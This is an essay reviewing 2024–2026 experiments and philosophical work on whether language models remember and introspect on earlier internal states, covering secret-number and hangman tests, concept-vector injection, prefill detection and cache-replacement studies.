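A person can think of a number, keep it to herself and answer questions about it a minute later. If a language model can do something similar, then at later tokens it must be using content that it worked out earlier and never wrote, which would count as memory on almost any theory. If it only ever works out answers from the wording of the conversation, a retained cache gives it little that it couldn't get by rereading.

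A model's cached states depend entirely on the text and the weights, so a choice the model never wrote down can still be recomputed from them. If a model silently chose the number 7, rebuilding the cache from the text would restore that choice. Rebuilding would lose information only if someone had altered the model's vectors while it processed the text. Some researchers have looked for silent choices by questioning unmodified models, while others have added a concept to a model's vectors and tested whether the concept affects later answers.

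### A secret number

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. The model's next turn was always the same acknowledgement that it had thought of one. The researchers then asked whether it was one particular number, using 200 separate runs for each number from 1 to 10.

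Everything before the question is the same in every run, so the model's cached states at that point are also the same, apart from small rounding differences, and the question can't change them. If the model has chosen 7 by then, those states reflect that choice, and it should answer "yes" when the question names 7 and "no" when it names any of the other nine candidates.

Huang and colleagues applied a weaker test, which also allows the choice to vary between runs, as it would between people. If a model picks number $i$ with probability $P(i)$, regardless of which question comes next, and answers honestly, then

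$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}\Pr(\text{yes}\mid\text{asked about }i)=\sum_{i=1}^{10}P(i)=1$$

Eleven of the 17 models had totals below 0.05, which means they denied nearly every number. Only three came within 0.2 of the correct total. The table shows how often one of these three, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, answered "yes" to each candidate. The temperature setting controls how much randomness goes into picking each token.

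| Temperature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 5.5% | 5% | 20% | 60.5% | 12.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 108.5% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8.5% | 89.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 98.5% |

Both totals are close to 100 percent, but at the higher temperature the model accepted 6 in a fifth of the runs and 8 in an eighth. A number fixed in the shared text would not produce this spread. The total near 100 percent also seems to be a coincidence, because it changed with the range. It was 218 percent when the range was 1 to 3, so the model accepted more than two of the three candidates on average, and 8 percent when the range was 1 to 20.

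The test can provide evidence that a model hasn't stored a number, but even a perfect score wouldn't prove that it has. People asked for a digit choose 7 unusually often, and a model could work out at each question that 7 is the most likely choice. It would then always accept 7 and reject the rest without having chosen a number beforehand.

The failures fit the re-perception reading, since the models apparently used the conversation to judge each guess when the guess arrived. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models mostly answered "no" because a guess among ten numbers is usually wrong.

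### Two longer games

Huang and colleagues also had two versions of GPT-4o play a game like Twenty Questions. Each model had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions, such as whether the object was heavier than an elephant. A game failed when no object on the researchers' list of 60 fit all the answers. GPT-4o completed 13.5 percent of its games without a contradiction, and the smaller GPT-4o mini completed none.

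However, this game is poor evidence about hidden choices, because most of the failures must have had some cause other than the model not having chosen an object. When the researchers named the object for GPT-4o at every step, it still completed only 21 percent of the games. Also giving it the correct rankings of objects by weight, size and so on raised this to 27.5 percent.

In the other game, the model had to think of four numbers, repeat them to make eight, and then follow instructions to move some, discard others and set one aside. The instructions guarantee that the number set aside matches the last one left. Models that answered immediately gave two matching numbers in 0 to 26 percent of trials. Reasoning models, which generate working text before they reply, did so in 36 to 100 percent.

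The reasoning models' success doesn't show that they had held four numbers in memory. They didn't have to give any numbers until the end of the conversation, so they could have invented all four then and carried out every step in their working text. Huang and colleagues therefore treat this text as a scratchpad that lets the models avoid the problem.

### Hosting a game of hangman

In hangman, one player thinks of a word and the other guesses its letters. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, made four open models the host. After four turns, they copied the conversation into several branches. In one, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. All five candidates fit the letters so far, and one was the revealed word. A model passed if it accepted the revealed word and rejected the other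 four.

The models were all reasoning models, so they could choose a word in their working text before the first reply. Chat software normally deletes this text after each turn, along with its cache entries. The researchers compared this arrangement with one in which the model kept all its working text and another in which it kept short private notes that it rewrote every turn. The table gives the percentage of 50 games that each model passed.

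| Model | Working text deleted | Working text kept | Short private notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 94 | 76 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 82 | 98 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 94 | 92 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12 | 98 | 100 |

The scores in the first column are about what guessing would produce. A model that accepted each candidate with a one-in-five chance would pass about 8 percent of games. The larger GPT-OSS model often made the mistake of accepting several words in the same game. In a similar game, where the model played a patient with a secret illness, both GPT-OSS models tended to deny every candidate.

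Keeping the working text nearly solves the problem, but it changes what the test measures, because the secret is now written down where the model can read it and the user can't. At later tokens, the model retrieves it as it would any other word in the conversation. The low scores without the working text don't isolate the cache's ability to hold an unwritten choice either, because a model that had chosen "jazz" in that text lost both the word and the states cached with it.

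Baldelli and colleagues also give a proof that the task is impossible for any system whose replies depend only on the visible conversation. Suppose the player has seen the pattern "_ a _ e", which fits both "cake" and "lane", and now guesses N. The host must reveal the letter if the secret is "lane" and report a miss if it is "cake". But the conversation is the same in both cases, so the system's reply can't be right for both.

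The proof assumes that the model could have chosen either secret in the same conversation. This is true if the model picked its word in randomly sampled text that the software then deleted, but it may not be true if the opening message determines the word. A system that always selects "cake" after a particular opening would answer every guess consistently, while the player still couldn't rule out "lane". A transformer could in principle work this way, with the word in its cached states and nowhere in the text. The proof therefore explains why deleting the working text is so damaging, but it doesn't show that a transformer can't keep a choice it hasn't written down.

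### Unable to store, or never chose?

A model could fail these tests because it never made a choice, or because it made one and later tokens didn't use it. The model's answers alone can't show which happened, but the way language models learn makes the first explanation more likely.

Suppose a model in training has to predict a conversation in which one person thinks of a number and another guesses 7. The number isn't in the text, so the model predicts best by giving "yes" a probability equal to the share of people who would have chosen 7. Settling on one number would make its predictions worse. Later training turns the model into an assistant that can play the person who thinks of the number, but that training may never reward it for choosing before someone asks. GPT-4o's answers, spread around 7, look more like estimates of what someone might have chosen than reports of a choice.

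If a person plays the game badly because she never thought of a number, her memory isn't the problem. To test storage separately, an experimenter has to make sure the model has something to store.

### A word to keep in mind

Lindsey told nine Claude models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". To measure whether they did, he derived a vector for the word by recording the residual stream after a request to talk about aquariums and subtracting the average for other words. He then checked how closely the residual stream aligned with this vector while the model wrote the sentence.

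In every model, the word was more strongly present than unrelated words, and it was stronger when the model was told to think about it than when it was told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as an instruction, but a casual remark by the user about often thinking of aquariums had little or none. In Claude Opus 4.1, the word faded to the normal level by the last layer, so it had almost no influence on what the model wrote. In the older Claude 3 models, it was still present at the last layer, as if they were close to writing it.

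This favours the working-memory reading to some extent, since the models kept a word active while doing another task and adjusted its strength to follow the instructions. The workspace experiments, in which "orange" appeared while a model copied a sentence about a painting, also lend this reading some support.

But "aquariums" is in the prompt, so the model could be retrieving it from the instruction again at each token of the sentence. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads attend to earlier tokens fairly indiscriminately and would carry the word forward anyway, while the instruction merely marks it as worth more attention. The experiment does show that the states cached while the model was copying the sentence contain something other than the copied words. Because it ends when the sentence does, it doesn't show that the model uses this information at any later token.

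### Changing what came before "bread"

The inserted reply is a better test of later use because the model has to answer a question about an earlier moment. In the basic experiment, an experimenter places the word "bread" in the model's turn, and the model then disowns it. To find out what this judgment depends on, Lindsey repeated the experiment with the same text but added the vector for "bread" to the residual stream while the model processed the sentence before the reply.

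Claude Opus 4.1 now tended to accept the word as intended. It made up reasons why bread had come to mind, though in one example it withdrew its explanation as too strange. Across 50 pairs of sentences and inserted words, adding the matching concept made the model less likely to call the reply an accident. Adding a different concept didn't have the same effect, and neither did adding the matching one only after the reply, while the model processed the question. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 changed their answers most often, but many other Claude models also did so.

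These results are hard to explain if the model judges the reply from the text alone. The same unrelated sentence still precedes "bread", so the model would disown the word again. Deleting the altered cache and rebuilding it from the text would also remove the effect. The model's answer about its past therefore depends on states it computed earlier.

Lindsey concludes that some models check the word against their earlier prediction, which he describes as a prior intention. The added vector could work this way by making the model predict "bread" just before the reply. It could instead make "bread" less surprising when the model reads it, and the model could later use a record of that low surprise. Or the altered states at the sentence could still suggest "bread" when the question arrives, so that the model accepts the word after recomputing what it would have said.

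Consulting a record of surprise would count as remembering, just as consulting the old prediction does. If the model works out the answer again, it re-perceives altered states rather than the text. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly, which shows that the vector had not overwritten the words, but it might still have changed what they suggested. Altering only the upper layers at the last token before the reply would be more informative, because the prediction forms there and the states at the sentence would remain unchanged.

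The routes also differ in what they reveal about authorship. In psychology, source monitoring means judging where a memory came from, such as one's own thought or another person's words. Surprise is a rough guide to the source. A woman who finds a word in her notes that she would never use may infer that somebody else wrote it, without any memory of how the page was written. A model that relies on surprise would infer authorship in the same way.

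### A concept added to an earlier turn

In another of Lindsey's experiments, the model had to detect and name a concept after a vector representing it was added to the model's activations. Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the best layer and strength, and it never reported a concept in 100 runs without an added vector. But Lindsey kept adding the vector while the model answered. The model could have been responding to this ongoing disturbance, so the result isn't evidence of memory.

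Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, removed this possibility. While Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers, processed the first user message and a fixed reply, they added a concept to its middle layers. They then stopped and asked in a second message whether the model detected an injected thought. Any trace of the concept in the second turn had to come from the keys and values cached during the first.

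The researchers supplied the opening words "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes". The table gives averages over nine concepts, including cats, love, death and programming.

| Information in the first message | "Yes" without a concept | "Yes" with a concept |
|---|---|---|
| Only a description of the experiment | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Also an explanation of how the cache carries information, and the abstract of Lindsey's paper | 0.8% | 39.9% |

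With only the description, the model's answers showed no sign of detection, but its inner layers did. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues examined them with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer. When a concept had been added, the probability of "yes" came close to 100 percent at around layers 58 to 62, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

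They consider several possible reasons for the drop, including training that discourages a model from claiming unusual abilities, but tested none of them. They do cite an experiment by Macar and colleagues on another model, Gemma 3 27B, in which removing directions linked to refusal raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent. The last layers may still help determine the answer, so a strong "yes" at layer 60 isn't necessarily an answer the model reached and then withheld.

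The added vector might simply make the model more inclined to answer "yes" to anything, so the researchers also asked unrelated questions. On factual questions with clear answers, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, the probability of "yes" moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. Random vectors of the same size also had almost no effect on the question about injected thoughts. But on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability of "yes" rose by up to 25.8 percentage points, and with some prompts it rose more than on the question about injected thoughts. Some of the apparent detection may therefore be a general effect on questions the model is unsure about.

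A bias toward "yes" can't explain how the model identified concepts, because in this part of the experiment the model had to pick the added concept from a numbered list in shuffled order. The researchers read its preferences from the inner layers and measured success in bits, from 0 if the choice carries no information about the concept to 3.17 if it always identifies the right one of the nine. The informative prompt raised the score from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, and the best of 24 prompts reached 1.66. With that best prompt, the readout gave the right answer 99.9 percent of the time for programming and 89 percent for death, but never for cats or bread.

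So the cache can hold content that appears nowhere in the text, and later tokens can use it. This is the clearest evidence for memory over re-perception, because the words were identical with and without the concept. It also weakens the explanation that models fail the secret-number test because they have nowhere to store the number.

The experiment provides less support for episodic recall. The standard question asked about an injected thought in the model's previous message, but the model usually did better on a vaguer question, whether some concept seemed particularly salient "right now". It was right 68 to 84 percent of the time on the vaguer question and 42 to 70 percent on the standard one, counting runs with and without an injected concept equally. The model could have answered the vaguer question from the concept's present influence, without connecting it to the earlier turn, which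 fits working memory better than episodic memory.

The model also seems to have had no information about how the concept got there. When the prompt wrongly described the change as an alteration to the model's weights, the model did about as well as with the correct description. The informative prompt improved the results for Qwen2.5-72B but lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75 to 38 percent, which is worse than guessing.

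### Noticing without naming

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (March 2026), Lederman and Mahowald distinguished noticing a disturbance from identifying it. They repeated Lindsey's experiment on the large open models Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injected thought in 4 to 54 percent of its coherent answers but named the right concept in only 1 to 14 percent. Llama's highest figures were 32 and 13 percent. Neither model reported an injected thought in the control runs, where the researchers injected nothing.

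Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers, 75 percent were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. The models seem to have detected that something was unusual and then filled in a common, concrete word. If they had partial access to the added concept, their wrong answers for "ocean" should more often be related words like "river". Wrong guesses also came sooner, about 12 words into Qwen's answer, while the right word took about 43 when the vector was added at a later layer.

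Lederman and Mahowald then added the vector only up to the end of the user's message, so that Qwen had to answer from cached states. Qwen reported a disturbance almost as often as before. It mentioned the right concept much less often when they added the vector at layer 50 or above, but about as often as before when they added it between layers 20 and 40. This may be because a vector added at a high layer changes only the cache entries above that layer, which leaves less of its effect available to later tokens. Naming the concept may depend more on these changed entries than noticing a disturbance does.

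As with the smaller Qwen model, a bias toward saying yes could be mistaken for detection. At many layers, Qwen reported that another model had received an injected thought as often as it reported receiving one itself. Even at a layer where this didn't happen, it claimed in 29 percent of runs to feel as though it had hands, and in 16 percent of its coherent answers it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injected thoughts more often than any of these, so some sensitivity remains after allowing for the bias, but considerably less than the raw figures suggest.

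Noticing an injected thought without being able to name it is only a limited form of memory. The causal theory requires a trace to contribute its content, and a model that reports a disturbance and then guesses "apple" hasn't recovered that content. This resembles recognising the man on the bus without recalling that he is the butcher, except that the man really is familiar, while the model may be responding to anything unusual. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues mention a study by Singh and colleagues that supports this worry. Models in that study that reported injected thoughts couldn't reliably distinguish a change to their internal vectors from a matching change to the text.

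A difference in tasks may explain why these findings seem to conflict with the successful identifications in the smaller Qwen model. Choosing from nine listed concepts tests recognition, while naming one without a list tests recall. People do better at recognition too. The list may help a transformer because the word "death" on it can produce a query that matches traces of that concept in the cache, whereas an open question provides no such cue.

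Lederman and Mahowald raise a different objection, that the added concept may continue to influence the model's choices without the model recognising it as something that was added. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. In their own results, the prompt with the best identification had detection no better than chance, so a concept can persist and affect an answer even when the model gives no sign of having detected it.

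### Finding the altered sentence

A question about where the disturbance occurred avoids the bias toward "yes". In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) first asked Llama 3.1 8B the usual yes-or-no question and found that the bias explained all of the apparent detection. At the setting with the strongest effect, the added vector increased the model's preference for "yes" by 3.19 units for questions about injected thoughts and by 3.22 for questions about simple facts.

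They then showed the same model ten sentences, added a concept vector to its internal states for one of them, and asked which sentence had been changed. The model chose correctly up to 88 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. It succeeded only when the vector was added in the first few layers, and accuracy fell to chance beyond layer 8. The residual stream in those early layers is still close to the input words, so the model may have picked the sentence that seemed to contain an odd word.

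Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, tested that explanation. They added a vector for a concept at one of ten labelled tokens, or at none, in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The models identified the right token 44 to 66 percent of the time on average, although the researchers had kept only the concepts that worked best in earlier trials. When the researchers put the concept's word into the text instead of adding a vector, the models seldom picked it out. Random vectors of the same size didn't work either. The models were therefore responding to something more specific than an odd word or a large disturbance.

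Zou and colleagues also traced the answer to two groups of attention heads. Heads in the middle layers influenced whether the models reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which position they reported. These later heads attended mostly to the token just after the altered one. When the researchers redirected that attention to a different token, the models most often reported the new position.

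Finding the position of a change is closer to episodic recall than noticing or naming the change, because the answer depends on where in the text it took place. But the prompt told the models to look for a change and listed the places where it could be. To recall the event, a model would have to connect the content with the occasion, for example by reporting that "death" had come up during the fourth sentence. In the experiments by Hahami, Zou and their colleagues, the models had to give only the position, and in the naming experiments they had to give only the concept.

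## What each reading implies for introspective access

A model that denies having meant to write "bread" is making a claim about its own earlier state. The claim can be true without being introspective, because a friend who knows how someone talks could make the same denial for them. Introspection requires access to the state that doesn't depend on observable behaviour. The three readings of the cached states differ on whether a model's answer uses such access, and researchers disagree about what else introspection requires.

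### What counts as introspection

Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose the least demanding definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They count a model's report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links the two. They applied this definition to Google's Gemini models. When they asked Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe how it wrote it, its account included reading the poem aloud several times, which it can't do. They concluded that the account most likely imitated what human writers say.

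Gemini did better when Comșa and Shanahan asked whether its sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, was high or low. The model has no direct access to this setting but can infer it from how predictable or erratic its own text is. The temperature therefore helps cause the report, and they count an accurate answer as a minimal case of introspection.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer reading when she wakes. If she concludes that she has a fever, her state has caused an accurate report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, meaning that the process behind a self-report must be more reliable than any process a third party could use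 with the same amount of computation or less. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as the standard human example, since a person can know she is hungry without observing her own behaviour.

The temperature reports failed this stricter test. Four GPT and Gemini models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a "factual" sentence, regardless of the actual setting. They also judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models judged it.

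Three of Lindsey's four criteria for introspection require a model's report about its own state to be accurate, grounded and internal. A report is grounded if it would change when the state changed. A model that calls itself a transformer only because it was trained to do so is accurate but not grounded. A report is internal if the state influences it without passing through the model's own output, which excludes a model that infers it is obsessed with a topic by reading what it has just written.

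The last criterion is metacognitive representation, which means that the model represents the state as a state. Suppose an experimenter stimulates neurons that push a model to say "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model might begin "I am thinking about" because that suits the question, and then say "love" because of the push. The sentence is true, but the model had not registered the thought before finishing the sentence.

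*Looking Inward* (2024) instead defines introspection as a model's access to facts about itself that can't be derived from its training data. It tests facts about what the model would do in hypothetical situations. Lindsey prefers to call this self-modelling and reserve "introspection" for access to internal states. The distinction matters here because a model could be excellent at predicting what it would say yet have no access to what it was about to say a moment ago.

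### Looking back at a thought

Some definitions of introspection seem to exclude past states. Comșa and Shanahan refer to a model's activity at the time of its report, and quote a definition by the philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish that mentions only "current mental states." When someone asks about "bread", the relevant state is already several tokens old.

Auguste Comte raised a similar problem about human minds in the 1830s. He argued that a mind can't observe its own thinking, because the thinker would have to split in two, with one half reasoning while the other watched. John Stuart Mill replied in 1865 that people can observe a thought through memory just after having it, and that they learn most of what they know about their own mental acts this way.

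William James agreed with Mill. In *The Principles of Psychology*, he pointed out that saying "I feel angry" is a different state from the anger itself, so even a report in the present tense describes a state that has just passed. Gilbert Ryle went further in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), arguing that much of what people call introspection is ordinary retrospection, and that a woman can catch herself daydreaming just as she can catch herself scratching.

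Comte's problem hardly arises for a transformer, because each layer reads states already computed at lower layers or earlier tokens. Reading a cached state doesn't alter it, whereas a person who examines her anger may calm down in the process. If Mill is right that we can introspect through memory, the fact that these states were computed earlier doesn't rule out introspection.

Ryle's comparison is less helpful to a defender of model introspection. Remembering that one scratched is also retrospection, and it doesn't require privileged access. A model that retrieves the word "bread" from its cache has only recalled something everyone can see. To count as introspection, the model's recall has to be of a state that an observer of the conversation can't see, such as the prediction the model formed just before the word.

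### Reporting what is currently held

On the working-memory reading, the earlier state is still available when the question arrives. Processing the question brings that state into the residual stream, and the answer depends on it. The model is then reporting a state it currently holds, so even a definition of introspective access restricted to current states would allow it.

In the experiments, a concept added during one turn affected answers in the next, which supports the claim that such states remain available. The weakest step is from holding a concept to reporting that one holds it. A person with the number seven in mind can say "seven", which expresses the thought without describing it, whereas "I am thinking of seven" also describes her. A model can likewise produce the word for a concept it holds without representing that it holds anything, as in the example of "love". This reading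 can therefore satisfy Lindsey's criteria of grounding and internality without explaining metacognitive representation.

This reading also predicts failures of readout like those in the N-back task, where models had the relevant information and didn't use it. When Lindsey added the concept "ocean" to a model, it denied detecting an injected thought and then remarked that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. If failures like this are common, a model's denial is poor evidence that the state is absent.

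Suppose the model was about to say "sea" in a sentence about a ship leaving harbour, but "bread" appeared instead. When the model is asked about the word, both concepts are available. A list of active concepts wouldn't show which word was planned and which appeared. The model also needs the link between each concept and its role, or it may accept "bread" merely because it is active.

### Testimony about an earlier state

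On the episodic reading, a model's introspective report resembles a witness's testimony. It is about a state at a particular earlier moment, and it can be wrong about the content, the moment or the source. A witness, for example, may remember a remark perfectly but be wrong about who made it.

Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set out the standard account of source monitoring in 1993. They argued that memories usually don't come with a label naming their source, so people infer the source from a memory's qualities. Memories of perceived events tend to include more sensory detail and more of the setting, while memories of imagined events tend to include more of the mental work that produced them. The inference can fail, as when a man is sure he locked the door but only pictured doing it, or presents a friend's joke as his own.

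The cache doesn't label who wrote each word either. The closest thing to a memory of mental work is a trace of the prediction that preceded the word, and a model could use that trace to infer who wrote it.

To see how, suppose the model had given "bread" a probability of 0.0001 and "sea" a probability of 0.6, and an experimenter who inserts replies picks at random from 50 words that include both. Either word then has a probability of 0.02 if the experimenter inserted it. If insertions and genuine replies are equally common, Bayes' theorem gives

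$$P(\text{inserted}\mid\text{bread})=\frac{0.02}{0.02+0.0001}\approx 0.995$$

The same calculation for "sea" gives a probability of about 0.03 that the word was inserted, so the model should conclude that it wrote the word. But if the experimenter always inserted the word the model rated most likely, the probability for "sea" would rise to 1/(1 + 0.6), or about 0.63. Only the experimenter's behaviour differs between the two cases, while the model's prediction and its access to that prediction stay the same. A model with perfect access to its past prediction could therefore still be wrong about who wrote the word.

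The episodic argument is therefore weakest where it requires the model to identify the source of a retrieved state. When Lindsey added a vector for the concept "bread" before the inserted reply, some models accepted the reply and invented reasons for it. They failed at source monitoring, because they were wrong about where the word came from. But if the added vector made their states predict "bread", their claim to have had bread in mind was a fairly accurate introspective report of those altered states.

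Questions about authorship often don't distinguish remembering a prediction from judging the text. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) asks a model whether someone inserted any of its earlier replies and allows only the answers "me" and "not me". A correct "not me" could come from a remembered prediction or from a phrase that the model would never use, which another reader might also notice.

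### Interpreting one's own record

Daryl Bem's self-perception theory is the classic source for the view that people know themselves much as others do. In his example, a man asked whether he likes brown bread says he must, because he is always eating it. His wife could give the same answer for the same reason. Bem thought people rely on evidence from their own behavior when their internal cues are weak or ambiguous.

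Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) collected experiments in which people seemed to explain themselves this way. In one, shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and 12 percent chose the pair on the far left, yet no shopper mentioned position as a reason. In several other studies, outsiders who only read about the situation gave much the same explanations as the participants. The participants were evidently applying common beliefs about why people do things.

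On the re-perception reading, a model's report is self-interpretation of this kind. The model infers from a record of what it did what it must have meant, as it would for anybody else. An observer with the same evidence and interpretive skill should do as well. The argument is valid, but its weakest premise is that the observer has the same evidence.

If the evidence is the visible transcript, the premise holds. Even then, a model has one advantage over other models, because it can run the sentence through its own weights to find out what it would say. The philosopher Alex Byrne describes a similar method for beliefs, in which a person finds out whether she believes it will rain by considering whether it will rain, rather than by examining her own mind. A model can likewise find out whether it would have said "bread" by considering which word fits the sentence. A copy of the model could do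 this just as well, and neither would need any trace of the original prediction.

If the evidence includes cached states, an observer who has only the transcript is missing some of it. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), Peter Carruthers argues that people know their own beliefs and decisions only by interpretation, but that the material they interpret includes inner speech and mental images, which nobody else can observe. Self-interpretation can therefore give a person an advantage over observers without any direct view of her own mind. A model that interprets a trace of its earlier prediction would be in a similar position.

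The size of the advantage depends on who the observer is. Suppose a 20-token question follows a conversation of 10,000 tokens. A third party with a copy of the weights but not the cache must process all 10,020 tokens to recover the states that the model can read after processing only 20. On a literal reading of Song and colleagues' definition, the retained cache may give the model privileged access because it reduces the computation the model needs. If the software deletes the cache overnight and rebuilds it, the model needs as much computation as the third party. Whether a model introspects would then depend on how a company manages its servers, which suggests that the amount of computation isn't quite the right measure.

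### What happens when the model gives its verdict

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) studied a variant of the questioned word in Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the model an open request, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting." In some runs they also supplied the first words of its reply, such as "Haggis is". After answering, the model had to say whether someone had written the beginning for it. In five subject areas, it assigned a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 to the answer that someone had.

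They then replaced the cached keys and values at the user's message with those from a different request, "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting," leaving the conversation's text and the reply's cached states unchanged. The probability of the verdict fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. In the opposite test, the model chose its own topic and the researchers then put in the states from the haggis request. This produced false reports of an inserted beginning in all eight areas they tried, although the best moment for the replacement varied.

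The replacement worked even when G. and Lindsey made it after the answer was complete, just before the model assessed itself. So the model made the comparison when it needed it, using states stored at the user's message, rather than retrieving a verdict it had reached while reading "Haggis is". G. and Lindsey also separated out the part of the change that lay along the model's internal directions for surprise and for the uncertainty of its predictions. That part alone did not change the verdict, while the rest reproduced the whole effect. At least in this model, the verdict apparently doesn't depend on a stored record of surprise.

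G. and Lindsey interpret the states at the user's message as a stored intention, but the result may also have a simpler explanation. The replacement states came from a request that named haggis, so the model processed later tokens as if the user had asked for haggis. A stranger who read that request followed by an essay on sushi would also suspect interference, without knowing the writer's intentions.

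The model's verdicts before any replacement are better evidence of an intention. Haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food", so the model must have judged it by something besides the request, presumably the food it would have chosen. The experiment doesn't show whether the model read an old choice from its cache or chose again. As with "bread", changing only the upper-layer states would help distinguish these possibilities.

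The same study shows that a model can react to its own text without reporting anything. Five models each made more confident predictions when reading their own answers than when reading other models' answers to the same prompts. Adding a direction for surprise to Llama's internal states reduced its confidence. This recognition apparently uses a different mechanism from the model's stated verdict, so neither is a reliable guide to the other.

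### The readings compared

Re-perception takes two rows in the table because its implications depend on what the model re-perceives.

| Reading | State reported | Route | Advantage over an observer | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | What the model holds when asked | Retrieval into the residual stream, then readout | Yes, if the content isn't in the transcript | Content is present but unused, or another item displaces it |
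| Episodic recall | A state at a particular earlier token | Retrieval of a trace with its occasion | Yes, if the trace includes the old prediction | Right content, wrong source or moment |
| Re-perception of the transcript | What the model would probably have meant | Inference from the text | None over a copy of the model | A plausible reason unrelated to the real cause |
| Re-perception of cached states | An interpretation of stored states | Inference from states the transcript doesn't show | Yes, over anyone who has only the transcript | Misinterpretation of a genuine trace |

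The last row is close to episodic recall. Both use a trace of the earlier state, and later layers have to interpret whatever a head returns. They differ only in whether the model connects the trace with the occasion or just uses it as evidence about what happened. Someone who thinks all remembering involves interpretation could reasonably treat the two rows as one.

### Access, use and ownership

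People often treat three separate claims about introspection as one: that the architecture allows access to earlier states, that a particular answer used that access, and that the model represented the state as its own past state.

The transformer architecture allows a model to read its earlier states, although each layer can read only its own entries in the cache. Pakniyat describes the cache as the model's internal state, in the sense used in systems theory.

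A model that can access its earlier states may still answer without using them, just as a woman who owns a diary may answer a question about last year by guessing. Only an intervention can show whether the model used them, so the experiments that add concepts or replace cache entries are better evidence than any number of plausible self-reports. In an online post about the experiment with concepts cached during an earlier turn, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues reason that if models can detect injected concepts, they can presumably also access their naturally occurring states. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but an injected vector may be stronger or more unusual than anything a model produces by itself, so a mechanism that detects injected concepts could miss naturally occurring states.

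The evidence for ownership is the weakest. A head can retrieve an old prediction and another part of the network can compare it with "bread" without the model representing "this is what I was about to say". Lindsey says that his experiments don't directly demonstrate metacognitive representations. He argues indirectly that a model can't answer a question such as "Do you detect an injected thought?" just by saying the thought. To answer "yes", it has to register something about its state, even if only that it was unusual.

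Zou and colleagues apply the same criteria to their test of whether the model can find an altered position. They score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't infer the position from what it has already written. They conclude that, before answering, the model processes information about its internal state and regulates how it expresses this information. They call this a functional metacognitive interpretation. Their claim is limited to processing and doesn't establish that the model attributes the altered state to itself.

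### The sceptics' case

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) give the most thorough criticism in *Can LLMs Introspect?* They accept privileged access as a requirement but argue that it isn't enough, because everything a language model does involves its internal states, including tasks nobody calls introspection, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They also require second-order computation, meaning that the report must come from representations about the model's other representations.

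Their example of something that falls short is a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an internal vector exceeds a threshold. The rule could be highly reliable, and its output would depend on the state directly rather than through any earlier output, but it wouldn't monitor the state as a state. We can't tell from accurate reports alone whether a model follows such a rule or monitors itself.

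Singh and colleagues also found that some experiments don't establish even privileged access. In a study separate from their work on induction heads, Ji-An and colleagues labelled sentences according to a model's internal states, showed the model some labelled examples and asked it to label new sentences. The model's success seemed to show that it had access to those states. But classifiers given only the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, did as well or better. When Singh and colleagues used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always choosing the more common label.

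They repeated this check on a study of conflicts between what a model knows and what a prompt tells it. The models had to predict which of three classes described the relative strength of their knowledge and the prompt. Llama 3 70B had predicted its own class correctly 46 percent of the time in one version of the task. A classifier given only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was correct 50 percent of the time.

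Injected thoughts meet the test of privileged access because the experimenter doesn't put them in the text. But Singh and colleagues found that the four open models they tested often confused injected thoughts with concepts the prompt had suggested, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. They conclude that the models detect something unusual rather than an intervention on their states.

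A defender can accept the finding but question how much follows from it. A model that mistakes a suggestion in the prompt for an injection may be right that its state is unusual but wrong about why. People who make such source-monitoring errors still have access to their thoughts. For example, someone who mistakes a dream for a real event still remembers the dream. This reply is weaker if a model can detect only that something is unusual, because it then has access to very little of its state. But models have picked the right concept from a list, or found the altered position while ignoring random vectors, which suggests that at least some have access to more.

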